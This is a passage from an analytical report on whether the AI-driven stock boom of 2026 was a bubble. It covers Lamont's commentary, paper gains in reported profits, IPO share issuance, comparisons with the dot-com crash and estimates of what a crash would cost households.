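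SK Hynix's shares did reverse, falling 51% from their June 23 close by December 4, when a 44% fall is enough to cancel a 78.6% gain. The comparison is rough because the June 23 price differed from the price at the end of May. But the worst losses came after a new Chinese competitor went public in July. If that changed SK Hynix's expected earnings, its shares could have been fairly priced both before and after the fall. A proper test would also need to cover hundreds of companies.

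### Paper gains in reported profits

Lamont's third post of June, *Waiter, there’s a P in my E* (2026), was about profits companies had already reported. S&P 500 companies' profits had grown by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, and he wrote that much of this growth was arguably not real.

US accounting rules require companies to count some gains on shares they own as profit, even if they haven't sold the shares. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, whose valuation roughly doubled in a funding round in February. Amazon therefore recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that leaves about $13 billion, more than two fifths of Amazon's $30.3 billion profit. The gain did not come from customers, and Amazon can't expect a similar one every quarter.

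Lamont cited Baolian Wang, who calculated that such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia added $69 billion to S&P 500 profits. Without them, Wang found, profits grew by around 16%, which is much less than the headline figure but still more than the 12% analysts expected before companies began to report.

This can mislead investors who judge shares by their P/E. The S&P 500's trailing P/E was about 27. If Amazon's stake in Anthropic gains $1, Amazon is worth $1 more, but investors who mistake that dollar for ordinary profit and multiply it by 27 will value Amazon at $27 more. Lamont feared a market-wide loop in which rising share prices raise reported profits, and those profits then seem to justify further price rises. The loop also works in reverse. Amazon's stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian raised its profit when Rivian went public in 2021 and lowered it when Rivian's shares fell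 in 2022.

Careful investors won't make this mistake, because companies disclose the gains, and analysts often publish profit figures that exclude one-off items. Lamont pointed to a 2025 study of insurance companies by Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, who found that share prices overreact to gains on unsold investments because investors don't pay enough attention. But it is uncertain how far results for insurers apply to Amazon, which many more analysts follow. Lamont thought the problem had played only a small part, if any, in the 2021 boom.

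He also expected the gains to continue, since Anthropic's valuation more than doubled again in May and Alphabet owned part of SpaceX. He was right about Alphabet, whose record second-quarter profit came mostly from such gains.

### How much changed in June

Lichtenberg's June 12 article was more cautious than its headline, and noted that Lamont "resists rendering a verdict". Lamont had called dispersion "only a minor bubble symptom", and it isn't one of his four signs. The "chaos" referred to shares moving violently in different directions, which can happen in a correctly priced market. Lamont seems to like dramatic terms, such as the Four Horsemen. He ended the post undecided whether he was seeing a bubble, a rational response to AI profits or a mixture of the two.

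Lamont changed his mind in June about circular deals, in which AI companies invest in their own customers or suppliers. In *Straight talk about circular deals in AI*, he had written that such deals would concern him if they distorted information about profits, and that most did not. In the post about paper gains, he withdrew that assessment, writing, "Okay, now I'm seeing these features." This was a clearer change of mind than anything he wrote about dispersion, but it concerned one possible cause of a bubble, not whether there was one.

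Lamont was more worried in early June than in January, but his main reason for saying "no bubble" had been the lack of share sales, which his June posts did not yet address.

### July to September: a calm index and violent shares

Over the summer, Lamont examined an apparent contradiction. The S&P 500 was no more volatile than usual, although some of its members, such as Intel and Sandisk, had doubled in a single month. Lamont (2026) explained in *The frenzied serenity of the stock market* that the two facts fit together:

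variance of the index = average variance of its shares − dispersion squared.

The three-share example shows this in simple form for one month. The weighted average of the squared returns is 275 and dispersion squared is 250. The difference, 25, is the square of the index's 5% return. The sharp moves in the two smaller shares mostly cancel out, so someone who owns the whole index barely notices them.

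Prices of options, which are contracts that pay out if a share or index moves far enough, implied an average correlation between large US shares of only about 8%, compared with 37% since 2006. A correlation of 100% would mean that all shares moved in step, and the figure reached 97% in October 2008, during the financial crisis. Lamont saw the low figure as evidence against the popular idea that index funds were distorting prices. Money that flows into an index fund buys every share in the index, which should make shares move together.

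Low correlation makes an index safer from day to day, but Lamont noted that it has tended to come before poor market returns. He again gave two possible explanations for the low correlation. News about AI might be helping some companies and hurting others, or enthusiasm about AI might be making some shares too expensive and leaving others too cheap.

In August he returned to the subject in *Crazy days in the stock market* (2026). Dispersion within the S&P 500 on July 30, when Microsoft soared, was the third highest of 2,855 trading days since September 2015. Only the days of the vaccine news and the January 2025 DeepSeek scare ranked higher. On July 31 Amazon gained $388 billion of market value and Apple lost $360 billion. Lamont wrote that he didn't know whether this was mania or a rational response to news, but he thought a rational response was plausible because the largest moves were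 all in companies that had just published results.

His September post, *IPOs of doom*, was about safety rather than prices. Anthropic was planning to go public even though some of its staff believed AI could kill everyone, and Lamont compared this to an IPO for the Manhattan Project. He saw reasons to think public companies behave more safely than private ones, including closer scrutiny.

### SpaceX and the return of share sales

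SpaceX went public on June 12 in the largest IPO ever. It planned to sell only about 4% of its shares (Fortune, 2026) and raised $85.7 billion (24/7 Wall St., *The $1.2 Trillion Stock Shock Coming in 2027*, 2026). That was more than a third of the $225 billion that Goldman Sachs expected all US IPOs to raise in 2026, which would itself be a record.

Many people still doubted that new shares would flood the market. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets*, Rebecca Patterson cited a Goldman estimate that companies would buy back about $1.5 trillion of shares in 2026. She expected buybacks and new shares to almost cancel each other out.

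By November Lamont thought the balance had tipped. In *The smart money is selling equity*, he calculated that US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the 12 months to November 12, equal to 3.1% of the market's total value. That was below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. But SpaceX accounted for $2.2 trillion of it, because Lamont counted the company at its full market value. The 3.1% is Lamont's own number, and the other percentages below are calculated from his figures.

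| How SpaceX enters the total | Net issuance | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| At full market value (Lamont's method) | $2.4 trillion | 3.1% |
| At the amount it raised | $278 billion | about 0.36% |
| Not at all | $192 billion | about 0.25% |

Lamont's method is a reasonable measure of how much of the stock market is made up of newly listed companies, but it overstates how much money investors had to find in June, which was $85.7 billion. The lower figures may understate future share sales, because SpaceX's early investors and staff can sell their shares once temporary restrictions expire. Goldman found that when a large company lists less than 10% of its shares, about 46% are available to trade a year later. It expected such releases to add roughly $1 trillion of shares to the market by 2027.

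EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026) gives another figure, $612.8 billion for the second quarter alone. That total cannot include SpaceX at full value, because other companies would have had to buy back about $1.6 trillion of stock in three months. The estimates differ greatly, but they all show companies issuing more shares than they retired.

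The sellers were a small group. In the year to November 2024, the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) bought back $144 billion more of their shares than they sold, according to figures from Lamont that Lichtenberg reported. In the latest 12 months they sold $276 billion more than they bought back, compared with net sales of $192 billion for all US companies except SpaceX. If both figures use the same method, the rest of the market bought back a net $84 billion, even after counting the smaller IPOs.

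Lamont suggested that companies were selling shares either because executives thought they were overpriced or because they needed money for data centres, and told Lichtenberg it "could be both". The need for money fits the pattern well, since Alphabet was selling shares and Meta planned to raise nearly $98 billion to pay for its AI spending. If executives in general had thought the market was too high, more companies outside AI should have been selling too.

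However, a company that needs money can also borrow. In *Bubble Watch, Part 3* (2025), Lamont argued that companies borrow and buy back shares when they think their shares are cheap. By the same reasoning, Alphabet and Meta would have preferred to borrow more if they had thought theirs were cheap in 2026. (They had already borrowed a lot, so they may also have wanted to limit their debt.)

Buyers can also lose money when companies sell shares for innocent reasons. Many cannabis companies went public in 2018 and 2019 because governments were legalising the drug, not because executives had spotted a bubble. Lamont found that cannabis shares had since lost more than 70%.

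### A 70% chance

In November Lamont told Lichtenberg there was a 70% chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble. His January headline had been "We are Not in an AI Bubble", but he said he "would no longer write those words". Besides the share sales, he pointed to inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates, which had risen by about one percentage point and so made high share prices harder to justify. He still thought the market was "not absurdly overvalued".

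The 70% depends heavily on how much weight SpaceX deserves. Before the IPO, Lamont wrote in *Waiting for the IPO wave* that a listing by only one of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would not be a wave, because a single company may have its own reasons for going public. In November he called the question "tough". He repeated that one company was not enough, but added that when a few companies dominate the market, a few may also dominate share sales. That is reasonable, but looser than the standard he set before the IPO.

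Some investors were not behaving as people do in a mania. In Bank of America's November survey, fund managers reported the largest one-month cut in their technology holdings since 2006. The investors who bought what they sold may have been less experienced.

Lamont said he would become certain if several things happened, including a successful IPO by Anthropic. Its shares began trading on November 19, the day after Lichtenberg's article appeared, and closed 17% higher, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026). Lamont had calculated that this listing would lift net issuance above its 2021 peak. Forecasts in June had put Anthropic's value at $1 trillion or more. If that was about right, Anthropic and SpaceX together exceeded the $3 trillion of new listings that he had earlier said would count as a wave. OpenAI had also filed for an IPO by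 June but was evidently still private on November 12, because the $192 billion that Lamont counted outside SpaceX was less than OpenAI's expected value of at least $850 billion.

Another of his conditions was hundreds of smaller IPOs, about five a week. The market fell well short of that in the first half of the year. Altimetry (2026), an investment newsletter, counted 60 prominent IPOs before SpaceX's, or fewer than three a week.

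The new shares also made ordinary gains on their first day. US shares have risen by about 19% on average on the day of their IPO. SpaceX gained 19%, according to the investment website alphasteve (2026), and Anthropic slightly less. In the bubble that Lamont described before these listings, many new shares would double in a day.

Even if all his conditions came true, Lamont would not expect prices to fall soon. He thinks famous IPOs signal the start of a bubble as often as the end. The Japanese telephone company NTT went public in February 1987, almost three years before Japan's market crashed. The browser company Netscape went public in August 1995, and US technology shares kept rising for more than four years.

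## Whether 2026 repeats 1999

Many of the people who worried about AI shares in June 2026 compared them with shares in the last year of the dot-com bubble, which was named after the internet companies whose shares rose fastest. Netscape's IPO helped start that boom, which ended in March 2000.

### The dot-com bubble, 1998 to 2002

The Nasdaq fell sharply more than once before it peaked in 2000. It lost almost 30% between July and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly failed. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn, and the index then more than tripled in 17 months, to a peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. During that rise, on January 4, 2000, it fell 5.6%, more than it did on June 5, 2026. An investor who sold at the January 4 close would have missed a 29% gain over the next nine weeks.

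Rebounds were just as misleading. The Nasdaq lost 37% in the ten weeks after its peak, then gained 35% in eight weeks, but by October 9, 2002, it had fallen to 1,114.11, 78% below the peak. It did not set a new record until 2015.

The Fed reversed its earlier cuts by raising its rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. In 2026, up to early December, it raised its rate only once, by a quarter of a point.

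Much of the money lost in the crash had gone into telecommunications. Companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. Traffic was doubling about once a year. Most of the fibre lay unused when lenders lost patience, and both companies went bankrupt in 2002. Their suppliers suffered sooner. Sales at Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, fell 30% from one quarter to the next in early 2001.

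### Valuations then and now

The S&P 500 was expensive in 2026, but less so than in 2000. The table uses the P/E and a variant of it, the cyclically adjusted P/E (CAPE), which Robert Shiller popularised:

CAPE = share price / average yearly profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation.

The long average stops one unusually good or bad year from distorting the ratio.

| S&P 500 | Around the dot-com peak | 2026 |
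|---|---|---|
| Trailing P/E | about 29 (March 2000) | 27.5 (March), about 25 (June) |
| Forward P/E | about 25 (March 2000) | 22.5 (start of year), about 17.5 (December) |
| CAPE | 44 (December 1999) | above 40 (earlier in the year), low to mid-30s (December) |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | about 6.3% (March 2000) | 4.5% (June 5), 5.0% (December 4) |

The trailing figures for 2026 come from Tully's *S&P 500 will return just 3% a year for the next decade* (2026) and from ABC News. The forward figures and the December CAPE come from 凤凰网's *华尔街押注“史诗级暴涨”明年重演，法兴大空头泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese report on the views of Albert Edwards, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale. The CAPE above 40 comes from the trading website Noor Trends. The CAPE later fell partly because an exceptional year of profits replaced a much weaker one in the ten-year average during 2026. The two CAPE figures may also be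 based on different measures of profit.

Bond yields make the gap with 2000 look wider. The forward P/E of 25 in 2000 meant that $100 of shares was expected to earn $4 a year, while $100 of Treasury bonds paid more than $6 with far less risk. In December 2026, the shares were expected to earn $5.70 and the bonds paid $5. Shareholders can reasonably accept less than a bond pays because they also hope for growth, but in 2000 they needed much more growth to catch up with bonds.

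A few companies did have P/Es like those of 1999, such as Marvell (near 100 in June 2026) and Sandisk (68). Marvell had lost money for five years in a row before it earned $2.7 billion in the year to January. Neither is large enough to affect the index much. By contrast, Cisco traded at more than 100 times its earnings in 2000, when it was briefly the most valuable company in the world.

### Why a low P/E can mislead

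A P/E is based on a single year's profit, so a share like Micron's can look cheap just when profits are at their peak. Micron earned about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2000 and lost money in each of the next three years, so a P/E based on its 2000 profit would have misled buyers.

The same problem affects the whole market. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs estimated that the AI investment boom had lifted S&P 500 profits to 25% above their long-run trend, according to 凤凰网. If profits returned to trend and prices stayed the same, the December P/E would rise to

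17.5 × 1.25 ≈ 22.

Each $100 of shares would then earn about $4.60, less than a Treasury bond pays. Goldman calculated that in late November the S&P 500's P/E on trend profits was still higher than it had been 83% of the time since 1990, although its ordinary forward P/E had fallen below its 30-year average.

The trend is itself a guess, because it projects earlier profits into a future that AI may change. If AI makes companies permanently more profitable, profits are not 25% too high. Dhaval Joshi, who expected chip makers' margins to collapse, told Lichtenberg that he would change his mind if margins returned to normal without reducing profits. That could happen if the companies sold far more chips at lower prices.

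Rob Arnott, founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, thinks the return to normal will be slow. In March he told Tully that profit per share had grown by more than 11% a year for a decade, almost twice its usual pace, and would now grow by 5.3% a year. Adding a 1.2% dividend and subtracting 3.4% a year for a falling P/E, he expected shareholders to earn about 3.1% a year until 2036. (The 3.4% doesn't quite match his forecast that the P/E will fall from 27.5 to around 17, because at that rate it would still be 19.5 after ten years.) Overpriced shares can disappoint their owners for a decade without crashing, which makes Arnott's case a useful alternative to the comparison with 1999.

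### Profits, losses and debt

Defenders of AI shares usually point first to profits. *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted the unprofitable technology companies of the late 1990s with today's giants, which have strong earnings and enormous cash flows. Roughly three quarters of the companies that went public in the US in 1999 were losing money. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of research on bubbles. In early June, Nvidia's market value was around $5 trillion, about 15 times its annualized sales for that quarter. Cisco's market value was about 28 times its sales in March 2000.

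The contrast is real, but it compares the best companies of 2026 with the worst of 1999. Microsoft, Intel and Cisco were all highly profitable in 1999. Cisco's shares still lost almost 90% of their value and did not pass their March 2000 closing high until December 2025.

Looking only at listed companies also makes 2026 seem safer than it was. Wang and Chen found the clearest signs of a bubble in privately owned AI developers, companies selling AI applications at thin profit margins, and speculative data-centre projects. In 1999, businesses like these would often have been listed, with public share prices. Wang and Chen's conclusion that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is a sensible summary of the evidence up to May, but they did not run the tests they proposed.

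The leading companies had little debt relative to their income. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reported that Nvidia raised $25 billion in June in its first bond sale since the AI boom began. That is less than a third of its revenue for one quarter, whereas the telecom companies of 1999 borrowed against revenue they had yet to earn. SpaceX looked more like those telecom companies. It sold $25 billion of bonds within days of its IPO, partly to pay for AI, and Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at the insurer Allianz, called the combination an example of a boom stretching "into bubble territory".

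The other big difference is that the fibre companies had built far more than anyone used, while the cloud companies of 2026 were turning customers away. Paying customers are much better evidence of demand than a claim about traffic. But Benjamin Horne, a software engineer who thinks AI is a bubble, argued on June 3 that AI developers sold access to their models far below cost and that much of the demand would disappear if customers had to pay the full price, according to Lichtenberg. Many internet start-ups of 1999 also used investors' money to attract customers. Horne may be right about some developers, but he gave no figure for how much demand would remain at full price, and falling computing costs reduce the subsidy each year.

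If a glut does come, the equipment will be worth less afterwards than the fibre was, because AI processors age much faster. Cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic 20 years later, so the companies that bought it from bankrupt owners got a bargain.

### Dimon, Dalio and a last surge

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on May 27 that there was "a lot of exuberance out there". Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, had made the word famous in December 1996 by asking about "irrational exuberance". Dimon named 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007 as years when confidence was high and trouble followed. He also thought that $10 trillion to $12 trillion of government borrowing over six or seven years had inflated profits, and that companies and investors might credit those profits to their own cleverness.

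Dimon's list leaves out the years when people were just as confident and nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often confidence leads to a crash. Acting on a worry that investors are overconfident can also be a mistake. The S&P 500 roughly doubled in the three years after Greenspan's speech, and even at its low in October 2002 it was higher than on the day he spoke. Dimon's point about borrowing is more useful because it gives a reason profits might fall even if AI succeeds.

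Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, told Bloomberg on June 3 that his indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation were close to their 1929 and 2000 levels but had not reached them. Outsiders can't check the indicators because Bridgewater keeps them private. Valuation alone probably doesn't explain why they were below their 1929 levels, because the CAPE was about 33 before that year's crash and was higher than that for much of 2026.

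Dalio also said that a bubble ends when many investors need cash at once. They can't spend shares, so they have to sell them to pay debts or taxes, and prices fall. On this account, a bubble can last for years after prices become absurd, which is why Dalio could see one forming without predicting a crash.

In February 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, forecast that a stock market bubble would burst in 2027. He pointed out that shares in small companies had begun to outperform those in large ones in April 1999, about 11 months before the crash, and were doing so again. But the signal rested on a single earlier case, and it faded within weeks as investors rushed back into large chip makers that spring.

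After the second June sell-off, Capital Economics called the equity bubble "close to bursting", Ma reported. It still expected a last surge to take the S&P 500 to 8,250 at the end of 2026, followed by a fall to 6,500 at the end of 2027. A final surge is plausible because sceptics who have missed large gains often buy late, as some did in 1999. However, this forecast is hard to prove wrong before the end of 2027, because any rise fits the surge and any fall can be the start of the collapse.

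### Fund managers and central banks

Many professional investors shared the worry. Fund managers surveyed by Bank of America named an "AI equity bubble" as the top tail risk, Lichtenberg reported in August. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage, so managers who chose this answer did not necessarily expect a crash. By November they were worried enough to cut their technology holdings sharply. But over roughly the same month, other investors put $150 billion into US share funds, the largest monthly inflow in at least ten years, according to 凤凰网.

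In its annual report on June 28, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared the AI boom to the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com years (Fortune, 2026). Each began with a real breakthrough and ended in a recession. The BIS warned that AI spending could turn into a "protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026).

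This warning is more about investment than share prices. A cut in data-centre spending would hurt chip makers but could help the hyperscalers' shares. Like Dimon, the BIS chose its cases from booms that ended badly. Its opening chapter, *Progress and peril* (2026), is more balanced. It cites some estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to US economic growth in 2025, and lists the sustainability of that investment as one of several risks, along with inflation and government debt.

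In December 2025, the Bank of England said US share valuations were reminiscent of those before the dot-com crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Its next assessment, the July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), used data up to June 25, so it covered both sell-offs. The report attributed part of the rise in share prices to good news about profits, but found that valuations had become more stretched on some measures. It also called the long-term profit forecasts behind AI shares "highly uncertain". The Bank did not predict a crash, and it has good reason not to, because giving a date might cause one.

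### What happens after prices double

Eugene Fama argues that people who believe in bubbles must be able to predict the end of one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied 40 industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and found him half right. On average, the shares earned about as much as the market over the next two years, so selling all of them would not have improved returns. But 21 of the 40 industries lost at least 40%. That crash rate is nearly four times the 14% that Advisor Perspectives (2017) gives for a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928.

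Averages don't show that some industries kept rising after their share prices doubled. US health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three more years. An investor who sold every industry that doubled would have avoided the crash in internet shares but missed those later gains in health care.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish run-ups that crash from the rest. Heavy trading and fast sales growth did not help in the US data. Run-ups that crashed were more likely to have rising volatility, accelerating price gains, many new shares, newer companies outperforming older ones and a rising market-wide P/E. Chip shares in June 2026 fit the first two well, and share sales by AI companies soon matched the third. The last two don't fit, because Micron, Intel and AMD are all more than 40 years old and the market's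 forward P/E fell during the year.

The semiconductor index had almost certainly met the study's test by June 3, since it had nearly doubled in five months while the S&P 500 rose only modestly. If chip shares behave like the 40 industries in the study, the chance of a crash by mid-2028 is a little over half. That estimate is uncertain because four of the industries came from the late 1990s and another four from the boom of 1929, so there were far fewer than 40 independent cases. The researchers found similarly high crash rates abroad between 1985 and 2014, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. South Korea's KOSPI had already fallen more than 40% from its record by December 4, although the study is about industries, not national indexes.

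### Statistical tests on AI shares

Economists have also tried to detect bubbles from the path of prices alone. The usual test fits an equation of the form

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + noise.

If δ is 1, price changes are unpredictable. If δ is above 1, each gain tends to bring a larger one, and the price is called "explosive". A bubble should produce this pattern because the part of the price based only on expected resale has to keep compounding. The researcher repeats the test over many periods and compares the highest score with scores from simulated prices that contain no bubble.

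New technology can make this test detect a bubble where there is none. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which investors correctly expected a technology to raise profits as it spread. The simulations contained no bubble, but the standard test found one in 93% to 100% of them, depending on the measure of price, compared with an intended error rate of 5%.

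They therefore estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019. They used this relationship to calculate what the index should have been worth from 2020 to 2025, and tested only the difference between that value and the actual index. The same method showed a weak sign of explosive prices from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI years. In the AI years, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level that technology seemed to justify.

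That result is less reassuring than it sounds. Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% more investment in information technology raises the Nasdaq's justified level by about 23%. The calculation thus treats hyperscalers' spending on data centres as a reason for higher share prices, even though people disagree about whether that spending is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can feed into their technology measures, and say the result does not prove that speculation was absent. The adjustment also made little difference to the verdict on the index, because the ordinary test found no explosive period in the AI years either. The data end in December 2025, before chip shares rose sharply.

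Volatility in share prices can also cause the test to signal a bubble where there is none. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) allowed for volatility that changes over time and required the signal to last at least two months. For 2022 to 2026, the standard test flagged 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies they studied, while their version flagged six. In May they reported ongoing bubbles in TSMC since September 2025 and in Alphabet and Micron since October. They found none in the Nasdaq as a whole.

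Sarkar and Wells call any explosive price rise a "bubble", whatever the cause, and their test does not consider profits. Micron's quarterly profit per share rose thirteenfold in a year, so its price could have risen explosively even if every buyer had valued it correctly. Sarkar and Wells also dated the end of a bubble in Nvidia to September 2024, but Nvidia's shares reached $147 that November and did not crash.

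The method dates the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, when the index was below 1,000. The index was higher than that even at its low in 2002, so someone who sold on the first signal would have done better to hold through the whole crash. The signal that the bubble had ended came in September 2000, six months after the peak, but it would still have been useful because the Nasdaq had about 70% left to fall.

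So researchers can identify shares with an unusually high risk of crashing, but they can't determine when to sell. They also can't detect a bubble in the strict sense, because neither test measures whether buyers expect to resell at a higher price.

### The June forecasts by December

On the morning of December 5, 凤凰网 reported S&P 500 futures at about 7,375, close to the index's level after the June 23 sell-off. The table shows how much the index would have to gain from there to meet the forecasts that banks and researchers made around the time of the sell-offs.

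| Forecast for the S&P 500 | Made on | Gain still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank: 8,000 at the end of 2026 | June 1 | 8.5% |
| JPMorgan: 7,800 at the end of 2026 | June 24 | 5.8% |
| Capital Economics: 8,250 at the end of 2026 | June 25 | 11.9% |
| Goldman Sachs: 8,300 within 12 months | May 29 | 12.5% |

The first three had less than four weeks left and looked likely to fail. Goldman's had until late May 2027. JPMorgan had also assumed that the Fed would not raise rates in 2026, but the Fed had done so by September. The bank warned of a "flash crash", a sudden plunge that soon reverses, in the most crowded shares. The S&P 500 as a whole fell more slowly than that, losing 12% between its record on October 6 and November 20.

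Capital Economics correctly forecast that the index would rise to new records after June and then fall sharply, but the fall started earlier than predicted. Dimon and Dalio gave no dates or prices, so events over six months could not show whether they were right.

The optimists were wrong about prices even though profits were excellent. Edwards calculated that S&P 500 earnings had risen 40% in 2026 while the forward P/E fell 22%, which together imply that the index gained only about 9% (1.40 × 0.78 = 1.09). Deutsche Bank had expected investors to keep paying around 25 times earnings, but they became less willing to pay for profits that might not last. In 1999, investors bid prices up much faster than profits, and the Nasdaq rose 86%. This difference is the strongest evidence against a simple repeat of 1999, at least for the market as a whole.

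By December many strategists preferred to compare 2026 with 1994. The Fed raised rates sharply that year and price-to-earnings ratios fell, but profits grew by about 20%, which prevented a large drop in share prices. The S&P 500 then rose about 35% in 1995. Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all forecast that the index would reach 8,700 by the end of 2027, a gain of 18%.

Edwards objected that shares had been cheap at the end of 1994 but no longer were. The S&P 500 sold for 15 times its trend profits then, compared with about 22 times now on the rough calculation above. He thought the index's next 35% move could easily be down, to about 4,800. Vickie Chang at Goldman Sachs compared the Fed's past rounds of rate rises and found that, among the milder ones, 1999 most resembled the present.

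The argument about starting prices is sound, but starting prices predict returns better over ten years than over one. Edwards had also expected shares to fall at the end of 1994, and he titled his latest note with a question about how much more humiliation he could take.

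## How concentrated the market is and what a crash would cost

At the start of June 2026, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 accounted for more than 41% of its value. David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, gave this figure in a note that Lichtenberg reported. Eight of the ten were essentially technology companies. In March 2000, the ten largest accounted for about 27%. Households had 31% of their wealth in shares, up from 26% in 2000, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026).

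### What an index fund owns

| | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 27% | more than 41% (June) |
| Technology sector's share of the S&P 500 | about a third | at least a third (June) |
| US share of the MSCI All Country World Index | about half | nearly two thirds (late 2025) |

The technology sector looks only slightly larger than it did in 2000 mainly because index providers put some big technology companies in other sectors. Alphabet and Meta have been in a communications sector since 2018, and Amazon counts as a retailer.

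Someone who puts $10,000 into an S&P 500 index fund puts more than $4,100 into ten companies. If those ten lost half their value and nothing else moved, the fund would lose 20.5%. A world index fund offers only limited protection, because nearly two thirds of it is in US shares and some of the rest is in TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

Trouble at one company can therefore cost money to people who never chose to invest in it. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026). The fall coincided with the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned less than two weeks later. If Nvidia made up 7% of the S&P 500 on October 6, its fall accounted for about 3.3 percentage points of the index's nearly 12% loss, or more than a quarter.

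The largest companies' weights mostly reflect their profits. Kelly's ten companies earned 33% of the index's profits, so investors paid about 1.4 times as much for each dollar of their profit as for a dollar of the other companies' profit. If that premium disappeared and profits stayed the same, the ten would lose 29% of their value and the index would fall 12%, but the ten would still make up a third of the index.

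High concentration has not been a reliable warning of a crash. At the end of 2007 the ten largest companies made up only about a fifth of the S&P 500, which then lost more than half its value. By the end of 2020 the top ten's share had passed its 2000 level, yet the index roughly doubled by June 2026. Concentration can also fall without a crash if smaller companies catch up. High concentration does mean that savers lose more if the largest companies do badly.

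### The warnings of record losses

After the second June sell-off, some experts warned that the fallout from an AI crash could be bigger than anything Wall Street had ever seen, according to *Should we fear an AI bubble bust?*, an AFP report by Iseni. They based the warning on the size of the companies rather than an estimate of the damage. The five largest US companies were worth $18 trillion, almost as much as China's yearly output, whereas the dot-com bust mostly wiped out smaller companies. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, said a hit to the biggest companies would "be felt across the board."

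On June 8, the *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) from CEPR, a progressive research centre in Washington, valued all US corporate stock at close to $80 trillion and put the market's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) at 39.6. If the CAPE fell to its long-run average of just under 20, shareholders would lose almost $40 trillion, or nearly $300,000 per US household.

That is a harsh assumption, because the CAPE stayed above 20 even at the bottom of the dot-com crash. The average per household is also misleading, because foreigners own a large part of the market and the richest 10% of US households own about 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold.

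Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second-highest official, published the best-known estimate in The Economist in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as large as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She thought it could reduce US consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by two, before counting any fall in investment.

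The table compares these figures with two others, from Bivens's Economic Policy Institute note, *AI briefing*, and Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026). Dean Baker co-founded CEPR, so the last two rows are not independent.

| Estimate | Assumed fall in US shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 25% | $10 trillion (US households) |
| Gopinath | As in the dot-com crash, about 50% | over $35 trillion (US households and foreigners) |
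| Baker | 30% | $24 trillion (all holders) |
| CEPR | About 50% | almost $40 trillion (all holders) |

The four estimates differ mostly in how far they assume prices fall and whose losses they count. Bivens and Gopinath both imply that US households own about $40 trillion of shares. None of the four calculates how likely a crash is.

The losses would set records mainly because the market has grown so much. CEPR found that it was nearly twice as large relative to the economy as it was at the 2000 peak. The increase was 50% for shares owned by Americans, according to The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*.

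### How much less people would spend

People who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. It is hard to measure because good economic news can raise both share prices and spending. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this by comparing parts of the US where people own different amounts of stock. When the market rose, jobs and pay grew more in places with more stock wealth. This happened in businesses that sell locally, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell to the whole country, so local shareholders' spending was the likely cause. The paper estimates that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

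If US shares fell 30% and households owned $40 trillion of them, the loss in yearly spending would be

0.032 × 0.30 × $40 trillion = $384 billion.

That is 1.7% of consumer spending, which was running at about $22.5 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The effect would take time, because people adjust their spending gradually.

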